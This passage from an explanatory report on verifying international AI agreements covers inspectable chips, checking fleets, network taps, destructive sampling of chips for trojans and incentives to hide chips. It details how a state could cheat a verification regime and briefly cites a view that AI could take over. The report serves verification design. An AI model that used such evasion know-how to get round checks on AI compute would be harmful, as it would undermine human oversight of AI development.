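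Each state has to trust its own chips, which is also difficult. Cankaya treats a chip as trusted only if the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. By that standard, an American verifier could not rely on chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The performance penalty would depend on how far a state's domestic factories lag behind the leading node, so a state with only an old factory would be little better off than one that used an inspectable chip.

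### How large the checking fleet must be

Suppose the verifier re-runs a share s of the main fleet's work on chips that do k times less work for the same power. The power needed for checking is then

checking fleet ÷ main fleet = s × k

If s is 0.1 percent and k is 50, the checking fleet draws 5 percent as much power as the main one. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of verification below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

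| Checking hardware | k | Fleet needed to re-run 0.1% | Fleet needed to re-run 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (28 nm), compared with a 700-watt H100 | 2.3 | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| 28 nm chip, rough physical estimate | 8 | 0.8% | 8% |
| Worked example | 50 | 5% | 50% |
| 130 nm chip, rough physical estimate | 80 | 8% | 80% |
| Emulation of the prover's chips | 10,000 | 10 times the main fleet | 100 times the main fleet |

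The share to re-run depends on how rare a violation the verifier needs to catch. If a share p of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random pieces, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When the pieces being checked are as small as single requests, sampling can make up for a very large performance penalty. In Cankaya's fleet, re-running 0.1 percent of the requests means checking 17 million a day. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3,000 requests that day broke the rules. Checking only 3,000 requests would support a much weaker claim, limiting violations to 0.1 percent, or 17 million requests. But even if the verifier re-ran those 3,000 by emulation, at 10,000 times the normal computation, the checks would take only about 0.2 percent of the fleet's capacity.

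The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a violation. This assumption is reasonable when the rule concerns which model the prover used, but less reasonable when someone has to judge what the model's answer was for. Training is also harder to sample, because one step can involve thousands of chips. A verifier could re-run one chip's part of the step, but only with a reliable record of what that chip received from the others.

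### Memory and rounding

A large model may not fit in the checking hardware's memory. DeepSeek-R1's weights take 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them would take 42 chips with 16 gigabytes each, even if the verifier checked only a few requests.

Checking is less urgent than serving customers, however, so a single chip could load the weights in pieces. The chip has the complete answer from the start, so it can process all the tokens together and read each weight once instead of once per token. At the first TPU's 34 gigabytes per second, reading all of DeepSeek-R1's weights would take about 20 seconds. Processing the tokens together also makes the task depend more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, and the TPU's penalty against an H100 is 2.3 for arithmetic, compared with 11 for bandwidth. The memory chips don't need to be inspectable if the trusted chip encrypts what it stores in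 them and checks for changes, as Wahby and colleagues' slow chip does with its hard drive.

Rounding is a more serious difficulty. AI chips usually use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the size of the batch, so an honest prover's results may not exactly match the checking chip's.

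The verifier could accept small differences, but a cheat could use that tolerance to hide data or run a slightly altered model. Cankaya prefers to reproduce the rounding exactly. The prover would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way it divided the work among chips and the batch size. The checker could then perform the additions in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software with a four-billion-weight version of the Qwen3 model, but has not yet made it efficient. Imitating only the order of additions should take far less computation than emulating a whole chip, but any slowdown still increases k.

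Using integers, as Huawei did with DeepSeek-R1, could make a prover's work easier to check, because a sum of integers is the same in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Some steps in a language model would probably still use floating-point numbers, so the prover and verifier would have to agree on exactly how to round those numbers.

### Keeping up with the network

A tap can't sample its way out of the speed problem so easily if it has to hash all the traffic as it arrives. A common network link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes 64 bytes in 64 steps, so a simple circuit handles about one byte per clock cycle. At 250 MHz, a clock speed that suits an older process, the number of circuits needed is

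50 billion bytes per second ÷ 250 million bytes per second = 200

The circuits can work in parallel if each one hashes different packets and the tap then hashes the results together. Assuming each circuit takes 10,000 cells, 200 of them take two million. These would occupy about 1.3 mm² at the density of the 28 nm chip from Bochum, or roughly 20 mm² at 130 nm. The hashing part of a tap could therefore be close in size to chips that researchers have already inspected, and its 200 identical circuits would be easy to compare with one another.

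| Connection | Gigabytes per second | Hashing circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside link with a speed limit (example below) | 0.3 | 2 |
| 400-gigabit network link | 50 | 200 |
| 800-gigabit network link | 100 | 400 |
| NVLink on an H100 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Memory on an H100 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

Receiving the data may be harder than hashing them. Fast optical links carry tens of billions of symbols per second, and Cankaya points out that turning the light into bits takes a sophisticated signal processor. That processor is hard to trust, and replacing it with many slow ones is harder than doing the same for a hashing circuit. Splitting the light also weakens the signal. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is studying whether simple splitters work on the fastest links.

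The states could instead limit the speed of the link. Huawei's 384-chip system generates about 750,000 tokens a second, or 3 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. Even if formatting and other traffic made the total 100 times larger, a link of 0.3 gigabytes a second would be enough, and two hashing circuits could keep up. Loading DeepSeek-R1 through that link would take about 37 minutes, which an operator could probably tolerate if it rarely changed models. A slow link would also make it harder to secretly join several groups of chips for a large training run.

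This works for running models because each group of a few hundred chips can handle its requests with little communication between groups. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier would have to put the whole cluster behind one set of taps or monitor the much faster links inside it.

### What researchers have built so far

The performance figures for these designs come from calculations, simulations and tests of separate components. Baker and colleagues write that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Cankaya describes the MIRI design as a draft that needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

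The closest precedent that Cankaya found for a small chip controlling a larger one is TrustGuard, from researchers at Princeton. Its "sentry" repeats the arithmetic of an untrusted processor and holds back any output until it has verified the steps that led to it. The researchers tested the design in simulation and built a prototype sentry on an FPGA, with only 3,543 lines of hardware code. The sentry is far simpler than the processor it checks because it doesn't schedule instructions or manage memory. But it checks an ordinary processor, which does far less arithmetic than an AI chip.

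Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an AI chip's power use at high resolution. These measurements could help identify the type of work a chip is doing, which is much easier than checking the results. For network links, researchers at Rice University have programmed a commercial switch to remove hidden signals from the timing and headers of packets. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, because programmable equipment is easier to subvert. According to Cankaya, nobody has made one yet, although it is the part of the design engineers could most readily start building.

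## Checking chips while they are made

Designs that keep the fast chip outside the trusted part still need some hardware that one or both states can rely on. If the states could confirm that a factory had made a leading-node chip correctly, that chip could serve as the trusted part and k would be 1. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to such checks from the firms and governments that hold the manufacturing secrets.

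### Where a cheat can alter a chip

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps from specification to distribution, according to ACM Queue (2020). SEMI, an industry association, points out that no single company can see all of them. The designer, the sellers of design software and ready-made circuits, the mask shop, the factory, and the packaging and testing firms each see only their own part. Ilhan and colleagues therefore model threats from the first design work to manufacture.

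On 25 August 2026 the US National Security Agency released guidance on threats to custom chips, which it sorts into 18 categories, according to ExecutiveGov. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, says the guidance covers attacks on targets including the design requirements, design software, bought-in circuits, netlists, wafer manufacture, testing, packaging, delivery and user documentation. Most of these attacks would be missed by a verifier who watched only the factory floor.

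Masks look like a good place to check. Each mask carries the pattern for one layer, with no other layers on top. Its features are usually about four times as wide as those on the chip, because the factory's machines shrink the pattern as they project it. An inspector can examine a mask without harming it, and one examination covers every chip the factory prints with it.

However, the pattern on a mask for a leading node differs from the layout file because the factory distorts the shapes so that they print correctly, and it keeps its method secret. The inspector would also have to know that the factory used the mask it had shown. A mask inspection would not reveal altered doping.

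### Stricter checks for more critical chips

Watching every step for every chip would be very expensive. Ilhan and colleagues propose tiers of assurance, with the strictest checks on the products and workflows where a successful attack would do the most damage.

The US military already grades its custom chips in a similar way. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels, according to what would happen if a system failed or an adversary subverted it. At level 1, essential military capabilities would remain available. At level 2, the consequences would be grave, but the military could fall back on other systems. Level 3 is for systems whose failure might threaten the government's existence or spread across many other systems. A component can have a lower level than its system. In a level 3 system, a component is level 2 if its failure or subversion would only partly degrade the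 system, and level 1 if the effect would be negligible.

NSA restricts these reductions by advising that no networked component should have a lower level than another if the two have a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. For example, a part that manages power may be simple and handle nothing sensitive, but NSA notes that it could still cause a catastrophe if an adversary controlled it. Under this rule, a cheap switch wired directly to an AI agreement's trusted part would need the same checks as the trusted part. The one-way links and taps in Cankaya's design could reduce the number of components at the top level, because they filter what passes between components.

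Level 1 would probably be too weak for an AI agreement. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide for FPGAs at that level, excludes the threat of an adversary modifying a whole family of chips at the design stage, which a state that controls its own chip industry could do. The highest level on NSA's scale of attackers' investment is a national priority, and an attempt to defeat an arms-control agreement could well be one.

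The custom-chip guidance of August 2026 is the first of three planned reports and covers only level 1. According to Rambus, it deals mainly with single dies in their own packages. Its primary scope excludes packages that combine several dies, such as the usual combination of an AI processor and stacked memory. Rambus has a commercial interest in the problems that remain, but these limits are easy to confirm in the guidance.

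### Destructive sampling

Records from the factory can be false, so a verifier would also want to strip and photograph a random sample of the finished chips. Suppose the factory has altered a fraction f of a large batch, and the laboratory images n chips without missing any alteration. The formula for re-running random pieces of work then applies to chips too:

chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

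because 1 − f is the chance that any one chip is clean, and the search fails only if all n are.

| Share of chips altered | 30 destroyed | 300 destroyed | 3,000 destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the verifier needs to sample about 3/f chips, where f is the fraction of chips that are altered. This formula is for large batches, and it no longer works for a batch of 100,000 with a single altered chip. The verifier would have to destroy 95,000 chips to have the same chance of finding it.

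Suppose a state has a million AI chips that record what they compute, and it wants to fit 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, with false recorders for a secret training run. Inspecting a sample of 300 chips would probably expose the scheme. The last row of the table supports Harack and colleagues' view that sampling cannot guard against a single altered chip that reads data from neighbouring chips.

Sampling reduces a batch's total computing power very little. Destroying 300 chips out of 100,000 leaves 99.7 percent of it. At $34,000 each, the price that Epoch AI gives for an H100, the destroyed chips would cost about $10 million, out of $3.4 billion for the whole batch.

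Photographing one layer of 300 dies the size of an H100 would take about 1,000 microscope-years at the speed of the Bochum experiment on a 28 nm chip. The smaller features of a leading chip would take even longer. Checking only a sample of chips would therefore still require faster microscopes, although they could damage the chips they image.

A verifier can save much of this time by using what it knows about production. If the factory altered a mask and used it for the whole batch, every chip has the same change in the same place. The laboratory could then image a different small piece of each sampled chip and assemble one complete picture. This takes no more work than imaging a single die, so it cuts the time by a factor of 300. This method would probably miss a change confined to a few chips.

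Records that link dies to wafers can help a verifier choose which chips to inspect. About 60 dies the size of an H100 fit on a standard wafer, so 100,000 of them come from roughly 1,700 wafers. If the factory altered one whole wafer, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 16 percent chance of including one of its dies. Taking one die from every wafer would guarantee including one and use up only 1.7 percent of the batch. A factory could try to evade this by printing some dies on a wafer with a different mask, but the verifier could then look for the additional mask change in the machine's records. Sampling and monitoring therefore work better together than separately, provided that the factory hasn't falsified the records that link dies to wafers.

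Real inspections also miss some alterations. If a laboratory has an even chance of noticing the alteration on each altered chip, as the Bochum team did with replaced cells at 28 nm, f in the formula falls by half. A sample of 300 then has a 78 percent chance of exposing a factory that altered 1 percent of the batch, and the verifier needs about 600 to restore the chance to 95 percent. These figures assume that the misses are independent. If the microscope cannot show the change, as with altered doping, a larger sample does not help.

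### Who picks the chips and who believes the result

The sampling formula leaves out the people involved. Participants at a workshop of cryptography researchers tried to work out a protocol for destructive sampling, and their notes appear as *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*. They assumed that the factory and the chips' operator might collude, so an operator who tested its own chips would convince nobody else. Their outline has four main steps:

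1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public ledger.
2. A public source of random numbers, which neither side can predict or influence, selects the chips to destroy.
3. The laboratory publishes its results.
4. Another random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

In one optional step, whistleblowers could put down a deposit and name chips to inspect. In another, the manufacturer could plant some chips it had deliberately altered, committing in advance to a hidden list of them and revealing the list at the end. This would expose a laboratory that reported every chip as clean without inspecting them properly.

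The participants did not finish a protocol. Their main difficulty was that destroying a chip also destroys much of the evidence. If a laboratory claims to have found a trojan, the manufacturer can accuse it of lying, and nobody can repeat the test on the same chip. A half-dismantled chip might still show the trojan, but it can no longer use its secret key to prove which chip it was. The notes include suggestions to watermark the silicon or to do the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. They do not specify what should happen if a laboratory misses a planted chip or reports a trojan in a chip that isn't on the list.

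Randomly assigning chips to positions in a data centre would weaken some attacks that need only one altered chip. If only 100 positions are sensitive, and 100,000 chips are equally likely to fill them, one altered chip has a 0.1 percent chance of being placed in one of them. Random assignment makes no difference against a trojan that would be useful in any position.

The first step also requires a complete list of the batch, because a factory could keep altered chips off the ledger. Factories already burn a unique identifier into each modern processor. Cankaya proposes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC commit cryptographically to its archive of identifiers. A hash of the whole list would do this without revealing any entries. The proposal is mainly meant for tracing smuggled AI chips, but the same record could define the batch from which a verifier draws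 its sample. The record alone could not prove that TSMC had entered every chip.

### Split manufacturing

*Concerted Wire Lifting* studied split manufacturing, a defence meant to let a customer get advanced transistors from a factory it does not trust. A trusted factory adds the upper wiring, so the untrusted one should have trouble finding the right place for a trojan. The trusted factory can use an older process because the upper wires are wider.

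IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded trials of the method in the 2010s under its Trusted Integrated Circuits programme. In 2017, NDIA, a US defence-industry association, reviewed ways to get trustworthy military chips from commercial factories and had a subcommittee on the method. The review recommended a new process for approving commercial manufacture of selected military chips.

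The overhead in area, delay and power depends on how many connections the designer moves above the split, and extra wiring layers can reduce this overhead. Even if congestion doubled the chip's area, logic density would only halve, whereas going back to 28 nm would reduce it 22-fold.

Weak security is a more serious problem than overhead. Layout software puts connected gates near each other to keep the wires short, and researchers have used this to guess the missing connections from the part of the design that the untrusted factory sees. Designers can respond by placing gates misleadingly or by making the circuit depend on a key that only the upper wiring supplies. The second approach resembles logic locking, in which a chip works properly only with a secret key. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a study of chip supply chains for the German government's cybersecurity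 agency, covers both methods and has separate sections on attacks on logic locking and on its fundamental problems.

Split manufacturing is also poorly suited to an AI agreement. It works by keeping the design secret from the factory, but both sides must see the design of an inspectable chip. A prover that has the layout file and controls the factory knows what every gate does. The untrusted factory can also still add small circuits using the layers it makes. The states could divide the work, with one making the transistors and the other the upper wiring, so that neither could build a trojan that needs both parts. But each state would then depend on its rival for every chip, and the second factory would need equipment that could align its wires precisely with the first factory's layers.

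### Trade secrets

Inspectors inside a factory would see how it makes its chips as well as what is on them. Harack and colleagues expect the home states of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia to treat this as both a military and an economic risk.

Counting chips is much less intrusive than confirming what is in them, because an inspector could do much of the work from the factory's gates and stockrooms without seeing any process recipes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft treaty, proposes monitoring the production of stacked memory and processor dies, then packaging, testing and server assembly. It also proposes tracking the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), monitoring new production is considerably easier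 than tracking chips already sold because so few facilities make AI chips, but this would change if production spread out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of factories as highly feasible, with a lead time of under a year. The inspections would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check a factory's capacity and look for unauthorised production. The paper also proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. The rating is plausible for cameras and inventory audits. But confirming that a leading-node chip matches its design would require the layout file and imaging that is still too slow, so a lead time of under a year looks far too short for that.

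Neutral inspectors could help with the secrecy problem. Ilhan and colleagues propose independent verification authorities that would see the sensitive material and report only their conclusions, along with ways of sharing data that protect privacy. Flashbots suggests a narrower version, a committee with access to layout files. Both rivals would have to accept its members, who could leak what they saw. For a leading AI chip, getting that agreement may be harder than meeting any technical condition.

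Arms control offers a partial precedent for protecting secrets during an inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States relied on equipment to confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet factory complied. Harack and colleagues note that work on such equipment began years before the signing, partly because it had to protect each side's security. But missiles are large, and the inspectors only had to rule out certain types, while chip inspectors would have to find an alteration of a few hundred transistors.

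The US government has tried a version of factory monitoring with friendly companies. Under an approach called quantifiable assurance, the Defense Department works with leading commercial chip firms to measure how well their existing procedures protect the chips, using data the firms collect at each step of design and production. The US Air Force's *MQA Report* quotes a congressional committee's statement in July 2022 that the department's microelectronics security strategy relies on this approach. Quantifiable assurance is much less demanding for the firms than admitting a rival's inspectors would be. But because the firms supply the data, the approach would have to change considerably before a state could use it to check a factory that might be trying to deceive it.

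Federated learning lets participants train a common model on inspection data without handing over their images. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends the others only the resulting adjustments. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) used this method to train software that recognises structures in electron microscope images of chips. The shared model performed better, but an attack could reconstruct sensitive data from the adjustments. Federated learning alone would therefore be a poor way to protect the layout of a leading chip from another state.

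Checks on designs may be easier to keep private. *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a way for a buyer to verify a ready-made circuit design before purchase, without a trusted third party and without either side revealing confidential information. Software converts the design and the property to be checked into a logical formula, then searches for a case that violates the property. States could perhaps use a similar method to look for trojans introduced through bought designs, but they could not use it to check whether the factory had built the circuit faithfully.

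Flashbots' other suggestion, a cryptographic proof that an image matches a secret layout, would address that last step, but it is still a proposal. Even if it worked, a dishonest laboratory could supply an image of a different chip. Both sides would still have to watch the chip go under the microscope, or trust the microscope to sign the images it records.

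## What the performance penalty means for AI agreements

States that cannot check leading chips in the factory have to decide which hardware must be inspectable, because only that hardware incurs the performance penalty. They could require every AI chip to be inspectable, or the network and host hardware around the AI chips, or only the devices that monitor the AI chips. Making every AI chip inspectable gives the best evidence of what declared chips do, but also gives a state the strongest reason to hide chips.

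### Three scopes for inspectable hardware

An AI chip that both sides trust could record all its work and block work that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues expect security features on the AI chip itself to leave the smallest margin of error when one state checks another's claims. Trusted chips might also contain a dangerous model by encrypting its weights so that only other trusted chips can decrypt them. But the performance penalty would apply to all AI work, from training runs to customers' requests. At a k of 8, the rough physical estimate for 28 nm, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply would do an eighth as much work as before. AI companies and their customers would lose that capacity, and the states would have to replace every existing AI chip.

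The middle option leaves the AI chips alone and replaces the network cards, switches and ordinary processors around them. A verifier could then learn what code and data go into each chip and what comes out, though not what happens inside. The cost depends on how much of a data centre's power this hardware uses. If it uses 10 percent, and inspectable versions need k times as much energy for the same work, then

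power needed = 90% + 10% × k

A k of 8 raises the data centre's power use by 70 percent, and a k of 50 raises it almost sixfold. Inspecting only the hardware on the links that leave a group of chips would carry a far smaller performance penalty.

Giving groups of chips only slow links to the outside could help enforce a rule against large training runs, and would also make the traffic easier to record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips, and says this should need only minor changes to existing technology. But training is becoming less dependent on fast links. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet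 speeds.

If only the monitoring devices have to be inspectable, the states add taps, sensors and a small checking cluster without replacing any existing hardware. AI users would barely notice the performance penalty, because it applies only to the small share of work that the checking cluster repeats. The assurance is weaker, because the sensors are imprecise. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so sensors might catch a large training run but miss a small team running a dangerous model.

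| Inspectable hardware | What states replace | Who bears the penalty | What a verifier can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip | The whole fleet | AI companies and all their customers | What each declared chip computed |
| Network and host hardware | Network cards, switches, host processors | Mainly those who run large training jobs | What went into and came out of each chip |
| Monitoring devices only | Nothing | Whoever pays for the checks | Whether a sample of declared work and the total computing match the declarations |

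### Hidden chips and the incentive to cheat

None of these options finds a chip that a state has not declared. Suppose a state declares N chips and replaces them all with inspectable ones that are k times slower. The declared fleet then does as much work as N ÷ k leading chips. If the state also hides leading chips equal in number to a fraction u of the declared ones, then

hidden capacity ÷ declared capacity = (u × N) ÷ (N ÷ k) = u × k

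If k is 50 and 2 percent of the chips are hidden, the hidden chips can do as much work as the entire declared fleet (0.02 × 50 = 1). If the declared fleet had kept its leading chips, the hidden chips would have added only 2 percent to its computing power.

A crude model shows how much better the search for hidden chips would have to be. Suppose a state values hidden computing in proportion to u × k, and regards exposure as a loss equal to its whole declared fleet. If p is the chance of exposure, cheating pays as long as (1 − p) × u × k is greater than p. To deter it, the verifier needs

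p = (u × k) ÷ (1 + u × k)

or better. The table applies this to a state that hides 2 percent, assuming that hidden and declared chips draw the same power.

| k | Hidden capacity, as a share of the declared fleet | Hidden share that would match the declared fleet | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 2.3 (first TPU against an H100) | 4.6% | 43% | 4% |
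| 8 (28 nm, physical estimate) | 16% | 12.5% | 14% |
| 50 | 100% | 2% | 50% |
| 80 (130 nm, physical estimate) | 160% | 1.25% | 62% |

The last column would change a great deal if being caught made the state lose more or less than its declared fleet, but the trend would be the same. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheater will choose whichever violation is least likely to be noticed, so a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. Perfect inspection of the declared chips adds little if hidden ones are easy to keep. A large performance penalty makes hidden chips more valuable, so the search for them has to be better.

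How damaging the performance penalty is depends on what the agreement is for. Suppose two states each start with N leading chips and agree to replace them with chips 50 times slower, but one secretly keeps 2 percent of its original chips. The honest state then has the computing power of 0.02N leading chips, and the cheating state has about 0.04N. That twofold advantage would be intolerable if the states mainly fear each other. But the cheating state also has only about 1/25 of the computing power it had before the agreement. If the states mainly fear what AI could do in anyone's hands, the agreement has still slowed the cheating state considerably.

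Hidden chips are hard to find by looking for the buildings that house them. A million H100s draw 700 megawatts, but 20,000 draw only 14 megawatts before cooling, so a building that holds them could pass for an ordinary industrial site. Ansari lists electricity records and infrared images of waste heat among the possible clues, but knows of no study that measures how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Chips also don't give off radiation that border guards can detect, as nuclear material does.

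*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities that could make chips below 14 nm in 2023, few enough for inspectors to count the chips leaving each one.

### The chips that already exist

Counting chips as they leave the factory does not help with those that have already left. If records missed 2 percent of a stock of four million H100s, the example Baker and colleagues use, 80,000 chips would be unaccounted for. At a k of 50, those chips could match four million inspectable replacements. A state could keep such chips without a secret factory, either by not declaring them or by falsely declaring them broken or lost.

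Replacing only some of the chips gives little assurance. Suppose k is 50 and the states have replaced 90 percent of their chips. The remaining old chips still have 10 percent of the original capacity, while the new ones have 1.8 percent. About 85 percent of the declared computing would therefore still run on chips that nobody can inspect.

The states could put taps and sensors around the old chips until the replacement was complete. But if these devices give enough assurance, the states have less reason to replace the chips. Replacement makes most sense if the states expect a determined rival to eventually defeat the devices.

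If a state could not obtain new chips, its hidden stock of old ones would shrink as they failed. Monitoring production before replacing any hardware would start this decline earlier, and the resulting count of chips would be useful whichever hardware the states later decided to make inspectable.

### The case that the penalty is unacceptable

Many policymakers would probably reject a plan to make all AI chips several times slower. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, sets two tests for such measures. They should cost little even if the feared risks never appear, and they should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Replacing all AI chips with much slower ones would clearly fail both tests. Inspectable monitoring devices could pass them, and Fist and colleagues want faster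 development of verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

The industry also seems to have little tolerance for performance penalties. Even the smallest penalty in the table, 2.3, far exceeds the few percent of extra cost that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept. Ansari did not assess how much governance hardware would add to chip area, power use or manufacturing costs, but expects these additions to affect the industry's willingness to adopt it.

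The state with the more advanced chips would also lose more. By TSMC's figures for speed at constant power, going back to 28 nm would cut speed by a factor of 3.6 for a state whose best chips come from a 2 nm process, and by a factor of 2.3 for a state limited to 7 nm. Both would end up with equally slow chips, which the US government would be unlikely to welcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American AI laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

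### The case for accepting or welcoming it

People who want AI to develop more slowly may see the penalty as a benefit. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not mention chips or other hardware. The public may also favour slower development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press–NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly.

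According to Ansari, the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a k of 8 cancels three doublings, or about 18 months of growth, and a k of 50 cancels between five and six doublings, or nearly three years. Developers could then resume growth by adding more chips, though more slowly than before because inspectable chips could not use newer manufacturing processes. These figures leave out better algorithms, which would continue to reduce the computing a given model needs.

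However, someone can support slower AI development without supporting slower chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability. Slower chips are an imprecise way to do that, because they delay safety research and every ordinary use of existing models along with the next dangerous model.

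### A cap on computing instead

A limit on how companies use their chips could be more selective. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The companies would then have to move computing power away from research that makes AI more capable.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a cap on capabilities research, those shares become 19 and 51 percent, and safety research also gets more. This cuts the computing for capabilities research by a factor of 3.4. Chips that were 3.4 times slower would restrict the research equally, but they would also cut the computing available to customers from 19 percent to under 6 percent of the original total, about a ninth of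 what customers get under the cap.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do most AI research.) They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

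A cap is easier to evade and abandon than a slow chip. An auditor can examine a company's records under domestic law, but a rival state has little reason to trust that auditor, so a cap between rivals would still need inspectable taps or sensors. A state that renounced the cap could also return its whole fleet to forbidden work the same day, while a state that had destroyed its leading chips would first have to make or buy new ones. The extra warning this gives the other side is probably the best argument for replacing the fleet, but it depends entirely on finding any hidden chips.

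### Evidence of tampering instead of full inspection

Ansari doubts that verification hardware has to be perfectly secure. Ansari's paper compares 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring research and development, or speculative. On-site inspections and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. Counters inside AI chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and guarantee processors all require research and development. A scheme in which several governments must approve a training run cryptographically is speculative. The mechanisms that a treaty most needs tend to be the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not on a survey of experts.

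Ansari bases the security requirements on what different attackers can do. Commercial firms mostly attack software and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups can also measure a chip's power use to steal its keys, or disturb its voltage to make a check fail. States can cut into a chip and rewire its circuits, but each chip takes so much work that doing this to thousands is implausible. Ansari concludes that for the first two groups, the hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, tampering has to leave traces that an inspector can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose verification does not have to make cheating physically impossible.

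This standard would make a sealed leading-node chip more acceptable, because the seal would not have to withstand every attack. But a seal does not protect against a trojan that was in the chip before it was sealed. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging the more serious threat from states, because it spreads to an entire production run. Ansari's methods for finding evidence include inspecting chips and cutting them open, so the proposal replaces full inspection of every chip with inspection of some.

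A backdoor that affects a whole production run would be present in any chip sampled from it, but fully imaging a leading chip still takes far too long. Tamper-evident assurance is therefore most convincing for a small guarantee processor that a laboratory can fully image. For a leading AI chip, it would have to rely on checks in the factory.

States may also object to trusted hardware that a foreign authority can switch off remotely, because it gives that authority power over their economies. Ansari regards this as a political problem that better engineering cannot solve on its own, and notes proposals to require several governments to consent to a shutdown. An inspectable chip would at least let its owner confirm that it contained no switch beyond the agreed one.

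### How long the hardware would take

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features for AI chips, and that the chips would then take four years to become widespread enough. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Such features can be imposed because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, even the fastest programme would finish only at about the time the concentration eroded.

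AI may advance a great deal in that time. Fist and colleagues write that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If the seven-month rate continued for five and a half years, abilities would double more than nine times, an increase of about 700-fold. An extrapolation that long is not very reliable, but even two years at that rate would bring a tenfold increase. *Pacing the Frontier* notes that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress further.

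Separate devices could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years, then add it to existing chips. IFP proposes a three-year programme costing around $30 million to produce a mature prototype of the processor and its enclosure. Manufacturers would then have to turn it into a product. IFP argues that the market will not develop this hardware in time for the data centres of the next few years, which will hold most of the AI hardware in use afterwards. If that is right, any early agreement will have to work with AI chips not designed for verification.

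Manufacturing time depends on whether the states accept the slowdown or make enough extra chips to keep their present computing capacity. At 60 large dies per wafer, replacing four million chips one for one takes some 67,000 wafers. An older factory that processed 50,000 wafers a month (an assumed figure) would need about six weeks. It would need almost two and a half years to replace the lost capacity as well, given the 22-fold density penalty for 28 nm logic. In either case, the states would first have to finish the design.

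Domestic rules could come before any of this hardware. Lifland and colleagues argue that the United States might start by pacing its own companies and then try to extend the rules abroad. A government can send auditors into its own companies, so it doesn't need chips that a rival can inspect. They add that slowing US companies would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from or steal. Starting with domestic rules could allow time to develop the devices that an international agreement would need.

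### Where US–China talks stand

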